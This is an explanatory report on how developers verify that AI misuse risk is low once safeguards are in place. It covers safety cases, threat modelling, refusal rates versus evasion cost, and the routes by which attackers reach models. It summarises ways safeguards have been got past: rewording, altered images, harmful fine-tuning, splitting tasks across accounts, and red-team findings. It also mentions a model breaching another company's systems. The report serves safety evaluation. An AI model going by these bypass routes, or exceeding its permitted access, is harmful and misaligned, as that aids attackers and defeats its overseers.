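# Verifying that the risk of AI misuse is low once safeguards are in place

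## What residual misuse risk is and what has to be shown

Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from people deliberately misusing an AI model after its developer has applied safeguards. For example, someone asks a language model for help with breaking into a computer network or making a chemical or biological weapon, and that help makes the damage more likely or larger. A safeguard is any measure that stops or deters misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or closing a user's account. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as ten expected deaths.

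The companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks stating what they will do when they find some. OpenAI's framework, for instance, permits release of a model with dangerous abilities once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Someone then has to check that the safeguards have done this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit sharply critical of the AI companies, lists questions a framework should answer, including what risk remains after every available mitigation. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that almost all of the companies' public frameworks fail to address questions of this kind.

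*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete worked answer so far. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and determines what the safeguards achieve by comparing an AI assistant that has them on with a version that has them off. The developer has trained this second version, called the unsafeguarded model, to answer every request.

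### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who calls a model safe from misuse may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The inability claim is that the model could not meaningfully help an attacker even without safeguards. Evaluators should test this claim on the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals hide what the model can do.

The safeguard argument accepts that the model could help attackers but claims that safeguards keep them from getting that help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument, classes the safeguard argument as "control" and distinguishes it from "trustworthiness", the argument that a capable system will consistently choose to behave well. Refusal training is hard to classify because it shapes the model's own behaviour, which sounds like trustworthiness. People who study misuse count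 it as a safeguard because an attacker can try to defeat it like any other barrier.

The marginal claim is that even an attacker who gets the model's help gains little beyond what they could already do. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for safety research to measure this gain, which they call harmful capability uplift, the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* also recommends assessing marginal risk, on the grounds that a model lacks the context to tell a harmful request from an innocent one, so much of the defence has to sit outside the model.

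The two claims call for different methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes red-teaming (employing people or programs to get past the safeguards) as the way to assess safeguards against an adversary, and controlled studies as a common way to measure what a model adds to people's abilities. Evidence about one claim does not establish or refute the other. A tester who gets a forbidden answer out of a model weakens the claim that its safeguards work, but if the answer is in a textbook, the claim that the model adds little is unaffected. Similarly, a developer who shows that its model adds little to what rival models already offer has shown nothing about its own safeguards.

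The marginal claim is also the easiest to abuse, because the baseline (the risk that exists without the model) rises whenever anyone releases something dangerous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also committed to keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level.

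A full argument usually draws on all three claims. Clymer and colleagues first argue for a limited form of inability: the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one pathway, or sequence of steps from intention to damage. Experts who have read the capability tests vouch for this. The safeguard claim then covers that pathway, and the final figure is the difference from the baseline. As an invented example, suppose attackers would cause 10 units of expected harm a year without the assistant (the baseline), 50 with the unsafeguarded version and 14 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards have removed 36 units, and the assistant still adds 4. Clymer and colleagues word their top-level claim both as a limit on the risk the assistant poses and as a limit on the increase it causes. Their calculation yields the increase, so a reader comparing such figures across companies needs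 to know whether each one includes the baseline.

### Why inability no longer carries the argument

For years, developers relied mostly on the inability claim, because models were too weak to help much with misuse. That claim fails once a developer's own tests show otherwise. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, capability tests have confirmed that the assistant gives meaningful help without safeguards, so the developer has to show instead that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model.

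OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties this switch to two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the cyber definition of Critical as a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

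In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It could no longer show that Astra was below the level, though it had not established that Astra had reached it. OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18 it repeated that Astra might meet the threshold, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that date largely from 2023. On September 1, in "Path to Astra", OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cyber.

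OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Human misuse is only part of the reason, since OpenAI had tightened its rules after one of its own models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

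The change came earlier in biology. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to reaching its High threshold, and in May of that year Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter tier of safeguards it had prepared for models with dangerous capabilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from many developers, found that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Giving good advice falls well short of producing a weapon, but this result makes it hard to maintain that models lack dangerous capabilities altogether.

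### The layers of safeguards

In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline requests that would help someone cause serious harm, for example by training it to follow a written set of principles.

Classifiers are separate systems that screen requests to the model and its responses. Clymer and colleagues describe an input classifier that checks every request and blocks harmful ones before they reach the model, and an output classifier that then examines the request and response together. Both log what they block.

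Monitoring covers a longer stretch of activity, because a request that seems innocent alone may look suspicious alongside earlier requests. This is harder when the developer has agreed by contract not to keep a record of customers' prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes one attempt to address this, in which automated systems analyse related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, while its staff cannot read the content.

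Identity checks, often called "know your customer" after the practice in banking, tie an account to a real person. Bans remove users who keep making suspicious requests, usually after a suspension and a warning. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks and bans depend on each other, since a ban does little to stop an attacker who can open a new account in a minute.

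Restricted access limits who can use the model. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong offensive cyber abilities before deploying it more widely, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits the decision with giving defenders time to find and repair exposed systems. When Anthropic released Fable to the general public two months later, officials worried that users would bypass the safeguards and gain access to the underlying abilities. For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted-access programs for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

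Developers can also support the inability claim by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this capability limitation. If it works, the other safeguards have less to protect. The taxonomy makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because measuring how well each resists new attacks is still an open research problem.

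### Why a refusal rate is not a risk estimate

Developers often report the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses, but even a high refusal rate can offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times. Suppose the model refuses 99% of these requests and, for simplicity, that each of an attacker's tries has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 1,000 times would get about ten useful answers on average, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

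Now suppose each refused attempt has a 10% chance of triggering a ban. The attacker gets 99 refusals for every success, and so about ten bans. If replacing an account takes five minutes, each useful answer takes about an hour longer to get. If identity checks stretch that to a week, each answer takes ten weeks, and a plan that needs fifty answers would take nearly ten years. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the identity checks raise the evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. Evasion cost is much closer to what we need to estimate risk.

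This calculation is crude. It can underestimate the risk because real attackers learn from their failures, and the 1% odds no longer apply to one who finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable bypass that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the expert effort needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The calculation can also overestimate the risk, because an answer that gets past the safeguards may be vague or wrong. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. They also account for the time that bans would take from an attacker. A tester who would have lost an account keeps working, and the developer adds the estimated time needed to replace the account to the tester's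 total.

Even a good measure of how hard safeguards are to evade does not show how many people would try, how long they would persist or how much damage a success would do. Methods for estimating residual risk from safeguard tests are still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured approaches that take account of individual controls, their combined effect and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

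### The order of work

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for evaluating safeguards, designed to apply to any kind of misuse. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on this sequence.

The developer first states what the safeguards must do. Usage policies tend to address the user, as in "users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyber attacks". The institute recommends that the developer restate this as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so, and specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Clymer and colleagues, for example, specify a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safeguard that stops this person may do nothing against a funded team.

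The next step is to describe the safeguards, which the institute sorts by function. System safeguards keep someone who has access from drawing out harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The scheme does not cover theft of the model, so even an argument that follows the five steps perfectly leaves out the risk from an attacker who steals a copy.

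The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or individual parts, testing them on existing collections of requests, or running automated attacks. The institute emphasizes the role of third parties, who may collect the evidence themselves or assess what the developer has collected. Current practice falls short of this scheme. GovAI finds that today's evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls and monitoring after release, which determined the outcome in the ban example above. GovAI also wants results for each major way of offering a model, since one model may reach different customers with different safeguards.

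The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment after release, because this kind of evidence becomes outdated as people find new ways to bypass the safeguards. Far more people are looking for bypasses than any developer could hire to find them.

Last, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the conclusion that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in sending this justification to outsiders for criticism and in publishing a version without sensitive details. But it lets the developer set the requirement, and a vague requirement is easy to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, says the company's directions on misuse safeguards are fine but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

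## Building the threat model: who attacks, by what steps, and where a model helps

A requirement that safeguards "prevent cyber misuse" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which attackers, attacks and kinds of help it covers. A threat model fills in these details by describing who might attack, with what resources, by which steps, and where the AI model would help. Red teamers use it to decide which requests to try, and analysts use it to estimate how many attackers are likely and how much damage a successful attack would do.

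The developer first chooses a harm and defines the people who might try to cause it. It then breaks the pathway into steps, finds the steps that currently stop most attackers, and works out which of these the model would help with. It uses those kinds of help to derive the requests or tasks that the safeguards must block. Some testing has to happen before the threat model is complete. For instance, Clymer and colleagues use capability tests to narrow a broad category such as cyber offence to one specific pathway.

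### Choosing the harm

Developers model only some kinds of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists four features of the risks that company frameworks handle best: the AI model adds to the risk rather than just replacing an equally good tool, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible pathway to the harm, and the harm could be immediate or irreversible.

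The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how threat modeling for cyber risks usually starts from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers identify these outcomes by studying past catastrophes like the spread of the NotPetya malware in 2017, and by surveying specialists or holding workshops with them. They then write scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

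Developers also need a threshold, the point at which a model calls for more tests or safeguards. A threshold can be set in training compute, which is easy to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. It can also be set in risk, the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate reliably. Most developers settle for a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that capability thresholds are also the main type in biology. Of the six companies whose cyber thresholds the Forum compared in January 2026, only Meta used outcomes instead, including the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from scams.

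The six companies' thresholds mostly concern models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or that carry out whole attacks by themselves. But only Amazon and Microsoft specify whose abilities the model would have to raise. Amazon's threshold refers to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, who knows a good deal more than a novice. Several thresholds also require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and developers have to judge what counts. The published thresholds therefore show roughly which harms worry the companies, but a threat model is needed to specify details such as who is being helped and how much.

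### Who attacks

A class of attacker is defined by its members' skill, money, and time, and by how many of them there are. The safety case from Clymer and colleagues considers a novice with $30,000 and counts only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts. Criminal groups have more skill, money, and time than the novice, and state-backed teams have more still, but there are far fewer of them.

The number of attackers is easy to overlook because red teamers see what one person can do. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This hardly matters if only five people would try, but if 20,000 would, it means about 18 more successful attacks. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one actor mount a single large attack.

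Company frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that they generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception, since its top threshold also covers a model that helps experts devise novel attacks on hardened targets. One reason for the neglect is that highly skilled groups may gain less from a model at first. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) draws a similar distinction in biology between the risk that dangerous abilities spread to more people (diffusion) and the risk that specialised tools extend what sophisticated actors can do (amplification).

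A developer worried about both novices and professional teams needs two threat models, because the two groups will want different help from the model.

### Finding the steps that stop attackers

Cybersecurity analysts usually lay out the steps as an attack chain. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery), uses a weakness to get in (exploitation), sets up lasting access (installation), controls the compromised machines remotely (command and control) and does what they came to do (actions on objectives). An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks one stops the attack.

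*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses this chain to work out where AI matters most. It argues that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which keeps most people from trying, and a model that does part of the work removes some of that protection. The paper compares its method to measuring inflation, since analysts track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

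To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's data on cyber incidents. They looked for attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
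- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that defenders do not yet know about

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that seriously hinder an attacker. They drew a first list from detailed reconstructions of real breaches and checked it by surveying ten offensive-security experts at Google. For thirteen major attacks since 2010, the experts estimated what each stage would cost a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

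| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be averages over all thirteen attacks. The dollar figures can depend heavily on a single attack. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average for actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

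The paper then tests Gemini 2.0 Flash on skills that the bottlenecks require, using 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. In each challenge, the model had at most 30 commands to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, including half of the easy ones but only 5 of the 40 rated medium or hard. It did best at staying undetected (40%) and developing malware (30%), and worst at gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). It often got commands slightly wrong or fell back on generic strategies.

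The paper concluded that the model could mainly help attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that existing tests concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a compromised system. Its scores are out of date, since about eighteen months later OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber. The method has held up better, but it was not fully carried out. The paper proposed a "cost differential score" to show how much cheaper a model makes an attack, but it reports only solve rates and a chart of where costs might drop.

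A bigger problem for a threat model about novices is that the survey shows where a Google expert's effort would go, which may differ from where a novice fails. A stage that takes an expert an afternoon may stop almost every beginner, even if the expert needs weeks for other stages and nearly always finishes them. The thirteen attacks also come from a list of high-impact cases, and failed attempts would reveal more about what stops people.

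### Attack trees, expert estimates and recorded misuse

A chain describes only one route to a harm, so an attack tree works better when there are several. The analyst puts the harm at the top and the different ways to cause it below, each split into smaller steps. If branches are alternatives, the attacker takes the one that needs the fewest resources, but if they are all required, the resources for each add up.

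Suppose an attacker can reach a goal in 20 days with a model's help, or in 35 days by another route without it. If safeguards lengthen the first route to 60 days, the attacker will switch to the second, so the safeguards add only 15 days to the attack even though they triple the length of the first route. The drawback of attack trees is that a complete one for a complex attack can have more branches than anyone could estimate.

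Where records are thin, threat models rely mainly on expert estimates. The Google survey shows some ways to make these more reliable. Rodriguez and colleagues split each attack into stages, asked for ranges instead of single numbers and had the experts rate their own confidence. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. For the other six, a second expert commented anonymously on the first one's estimate. Even so, ten people from one company may overlook the same things. SaferAI, a nonprofit, builds quantitative risk models from expert estimates of this kind, so errors in the estimates carry over into the final figure.

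Records of real misuse can help check both attack chains and expert judgments. If attackers keep asking models for help with a step rated as easy in the threat model, that rating is probably wrong. But such records cover only misuse that someone noticed. One of the main datasets behind the Google framework consists of Gemini activity by hacking groups that Google had already identified. It is unlikely to include lone novices or people who used another company's model.

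In a case study of AI-assisted phishing, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) splits qualitative descriptions of the threat into variables that analysts can measure and monitor, then recombines them into a risk estimate. This method suits common attacks such as phishing, for which there is plenty of data.

Once the developer knows the bottlenecks, it can test the model on each, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a bottleneck assessment. This method works well as long as experts understand what stops attackers. If the model fails at a necessary step, that step remains a barrier. When no identifiable bottleneck remains, the developer can instead run a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without. A simulation does not depend on identifying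 the right bottlenecks, but it takes longer and the methods are newer.

### An invented attack on a regional utility

In a hypothetical case, a lone novice with less than $30,000 spends several months trying to disrupt a regional utility by cyberattack. The harm is a loss of service across the region. The table sets out the stages of the attack in general terms, with assumptions about which ones stop most novices today.

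| Stage | What stands in the novice's way | Help that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the utility | Mostly time | Little beyond faster searching |
| Preparing tools | **Bottleneck:** making software that works and goes unnoticed | Writing, adapting and repairing it |
| Getting into the office network | Repeated failures, which persistence can overcome | More convincing attempts, and more of them |
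| Reaching the systems that run the service | **Bottleneck:** many decisions in an unfamiliar network, under the eyes of defenders | Advice fitted to what the novice finds, or a program that does the work |
| Disrupting the service | **Bottleneck:** specialist knowledge of industrial equipment | Explanations and troubleshooting |

Help with studying the utility would save this novice some time, but it would not get them past anything that stops them now. To get past the bottlenecks, they need working tools, guidance that responds to the specific situation they face, and an engineer's knowledge. A useful requirement is therefore that the safeguards keep such a person from getting help with the bottlenecks for the time and money they would be willing to spend.

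The table assumes that the novice prepares the tools alone. With $30,000 they might buy tools instead, which an attack tree would show as a second branch. If buying is realistic, preparing tools is less of a bottleneck than the table suggests, and the model's help with that step adds less to the baseline.

Specialists would need to check all of this. The Google survey offers limited support, because only two of its thirteen attacks hit critical infrastructure (Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and Iran's nuclear programme, with the Stuxnet malware), and neither was the work of a lone novice.

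### From steps to requests

Safeguards act on requests, so the developer has to translate the bottlenecks into requests a user would make or tasks they would delegate. Clymer and colleagues propose that threat-modelling experts write this set of requests. Covering every route to harm may be impractical, so they allow a smaller set with requests for each stage, in the proportions an attacker would make them. Experts and studies of how people use the model can supply these proportions.

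The mix of requests in a test set can greatly change the measured block rate. Suppose safeguards block 95% of requests for harmful code but only 50% of troubleshooting questions. If four-fifths of the test requests are for code and the rest are troubleshooting questions, the block rate is 86%. If real attackers send the two in reverse proportion, the same safeguards block only 59% of their requests.

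An attacker can often get the same information by rewording a request to look innocent. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red teamers phrase requests however they like, so each item in the set is a piece of information to obtain. In the utility case, an item might be a correct diagnosis of why a tool fails, whether the red teamer gets it in one answer or pieces it together from twenty.

Some requests are too dangerous to show to red teamers. The developer may substitute safer ones, but has to justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly to refuse the substitutes. It should also keep the set of requests away from the team that builds the safeguards. Otherwise that team may, even unintentionally, tune the safeguards to these particular requests.

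### How a threat model goes wrong

Omitting a pathway is the most serious error in a threat model, because tests of the listed pathways cannot reveal it. For example, a developer may study how a model could help someone build a weapon but overlook how it could help someone steal one, which the Frontier Model Forum notes requires a different test. If the single-pathway claim in the safety case from Clymer and colleagues is false, the final risk figure is too low, however good the safeguards are. Developers may discover the omission when a real incident matches none of the listed pathways. Reviewers can look for it earlier by giving a second group of experts only the harm and the attacker, asking them to work out the pathways themselves, and comparing the two lists.

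Developers can also misjudge the attacker's capability. Assuming too weak an attacker makes safeguards look better than they are, and the sign of this error is that outsiders with modest resources manage what the threat model treats as out of reach. Assuming a very strong attacker is safer when testing how long safeguards hold out, but it can mislead when measuring uplift, because an expert who can already do most of the work gains little from the model. The developer could then report low uplift while novices gain a great deal. Reviewers can test for both errors by rerunning the analysis with different levels of skill, money and time. If the estimate jumps when the budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000, the conclusion depends on knowing the attacker's budget more precisely than anyone can.

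When the request set is too narrow, safeguards score well on it but fail on other requests for the same help. A reviewer can have independent experts write a fresh set for the same pathway and compare the block rates. A large gap means the original set did not represent the pathway, or the safeguards were fitted too closely to that set. Request sets for cyber misuse are especially likely to be too narrow because there are so many routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be unusually easy to get help with, such as those closest to legitimate work. If red teamers cannot get help even with these, they probably cannot get it with the rest, though that inference needs its own support from evidence or expert judgement.

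A threat model built for chat can fail once users have agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves. In the utility example, a chat model advises the novice on how to move through the network, and the novice may misunderstand the advice or lose patience. An agent could remove both obstacles by doing the work itself. A threat model may have this flaw if a person performs every action in it and the AI only answers questions. Reviewers can repeat the capability tests with the tools that customers will have and see which bottlenecks remain.

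Tests should also cover combinations of models, and of models with specialised software. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models, one good at ideas and the other at implementation, might together get past a bottleneck that neither could get past alone. Its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, raises the same concern about agents that operate specialised biological software. According to the research organisation RAND, such software generally takes expertise to use, which keeps non-experts out, and agents may weaken that barrier.

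Even a sound threat model goes out of date, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends updating it and its assumptions as new incident reports, capability tests and security research come in.

### Few slow attempts or many quick ones

Biological and cyber threat models tend to differ in how many attempts they involve and how much harm each attempt could do. The biological attacks developers fear most would involve few attempts, months of work and a small chance of enormous harm. Much cybercrime involves many quick attempts, most of which do limited damage. Both patterns can produce the same expected harm. For example, two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, produce an expected 200 units a year, as do 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of causing one unit.

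With 200 successful cyber attacks a year, incident data will soon contradict a threat model that is badly wrong. Under the biological figures, an attack succeeds only about once in fifty years, so developers have to rely on expert judgement and simulations, and decades could pass before any evidence contradicts a bad estimate.

Biological and cyber attackers also face different barriers. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model can advise on but cannot supply. Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, where an agent can carry it out, so a model can also increase the number of attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish uplift in capability, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from uplift in throughput, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. Clymer and colleagues' calculation assumes a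 fixed number of attempts per year, so it would miss much of the harm from a model that lets one criminal attack a thousand targets instead of ten.

An attack's speed matters most for the developer's response. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer up to a month to correct a deployment that has become too risky, on the assumption that an attacker needs much longer to cause large-scale harm. The utility attack fits this assumption, even though it is a cyberattack, because the novice needs several months. An attack that takes a few days does not fit, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. The damage may be done before the developer notices and fixes the bypass, so the safeguards already in place have to stop the attack.

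## Listing every route an attacker has to the model

A threat model specifies which requests the safeguards must block, but an attacker also chooses how to send them. The same request can reach a model through a chat app, a customer's own software or a coding tool, and each may have different safeguards. A test result therefore holds only for the route the testers used. These routes make up the model's attack surface, and a developer who claims that safeguards prevent misuse has to account for all of them.

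Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 show how much the risk of misuse can depend on the route. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that both this model and its predecessor were more open to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that in one pilot test, the model put detailed instructions for a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, so a developer who tested only text would have missed this problem. Anthropic concluded that its standard training probably works less well when the model operates a graphical interface.

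### How far safety depends on context

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

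Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context and that models should refuse to produce it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. It makes sense for the model itself to refuse to give complete instructions for making a chemical weapon, because they are dangerous in almost anyone's hands and very few people legitimately need them.

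In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule, but they corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. Many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which the two consider a worthwhile trade, but refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Whether to refuse a whole class of requests therefore depends on how much legitimate use the developer would lose.

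Blocking weapon instructions does little harm to legitimate users, but blocking cybersecurity requests does a lot, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It planned to block high-risk cybersecurity work, including penetration testing, in Claude Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

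The essay played down the biological risk because information about pathogens is easy to find and the laboratory work is the hard part. That argument is weaker now because the AI Security Institute found that models outperform experts at troubleshooting experiments, so they can help with some of the laboratory work too. But this strengthens the point about context, since a question about a failed experiment looks the same whether a student or an attacker asks it.

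Developers can mostly test whether the model and its classifiers block requests that are dangerous in any context. When a request has both good and bad uses, protection depends on knowing who is asking and what else they have asked, and the safeguards that use this information vary most from one route to another.

### The routes and the safeguards on each

In a chat app, the developer controls nearly everything. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), stores the conversation and knows which account it came from, so it can use every safeguard described earlier. Even so, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, got past the safeguards of four leading chat apps. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that they tested two apps on a bombing scenario and two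 on an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first, but each produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Developers may not have built dedicated classifiers for these scenarios, so the result does not show how the apps would handle requests about biological weapons.

The API lets customers connect their own software to the model, which also gives an attacker more to manipulate. The customer usually writes the system prompt and sends the message history with each request, so the history can contain replies the model never gave. Files, images and the results of outside tools also reach the model, and a text-only classifier will miss what is in an image.

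The evaluation firm Vals tested the API with simulated drone images in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that GPT-6 Astra marked at least one potential military target in 6% of its responses, but in 92% when the researchers presented the scene as a video game. In another experiment, altering the images cut Claude Opus 5.5's refusals from about 90% to 20%. No API classifier blocked any of the requests. The figures count any marked target, correct or not, and the classifiers may not have covered military targeting at all. Still, altering the images exposed a weakness that text-only testing could not have revealed.

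An API customer may be a company with thousands of users of its own. The developer can ban the company but may not know which user sent a harmful request unless the company passes on that information.

A coding agent may do the harmful part of the work in a command it runs or a file it edits while the conversation looks harmless, so classifiers and monitors have to cover those actions as well as the conversation.

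Fine-tuning services let customers train a model further on their own examples, which can undo its refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Developers can screen the training examples and keep their classifiers running on the finished model. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the developers' earlier test results about its refusals no longer apply.

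Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft resell access to other developers' models. A resold model keeps its refusal training, but it may run without the developer's classifiers unless the two companies arrange to include them. The reseller also knows who the customer is and often keeps the logs, so monitoring and bans may depend on its staff. An attacker whom the developer has banned might open an account with the reseller instead.

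Some developers offer vetted users a less restricted version of a model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are two versions of one model. Where the developer has relaxed refusals and classifiers, it has to rely more on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse, and tests of the public version provide little evidence of how well those work.

An attacker using a stolen or shared account gets past identity checks because the developer checked someone else. The attacker still faces refusals and classifiers, but if the account is vetted, they also get its relaxed restrictions. The developer has to notice that someone else is using the account, perhaps because the location is unusual or the kind of work suddenly changes.

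Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the files that make up the model), or someone steals or leaks them, almost no safeguards remain. Anyone with the files can run the model without classifiers, logs or bans and can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still help. A developer that publishes the weights therefore has to rely mainly on showing that the model cannot help attackers much or adds little to what they already have. If the developer keeps the weights private, it also needs evidence that its security would prevent theft.

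### Requests that look harmless one at a time

An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then spread the parts over a conversation, several sessions, several accounts or several models. Each of these steps makes the whole task harder to detect.

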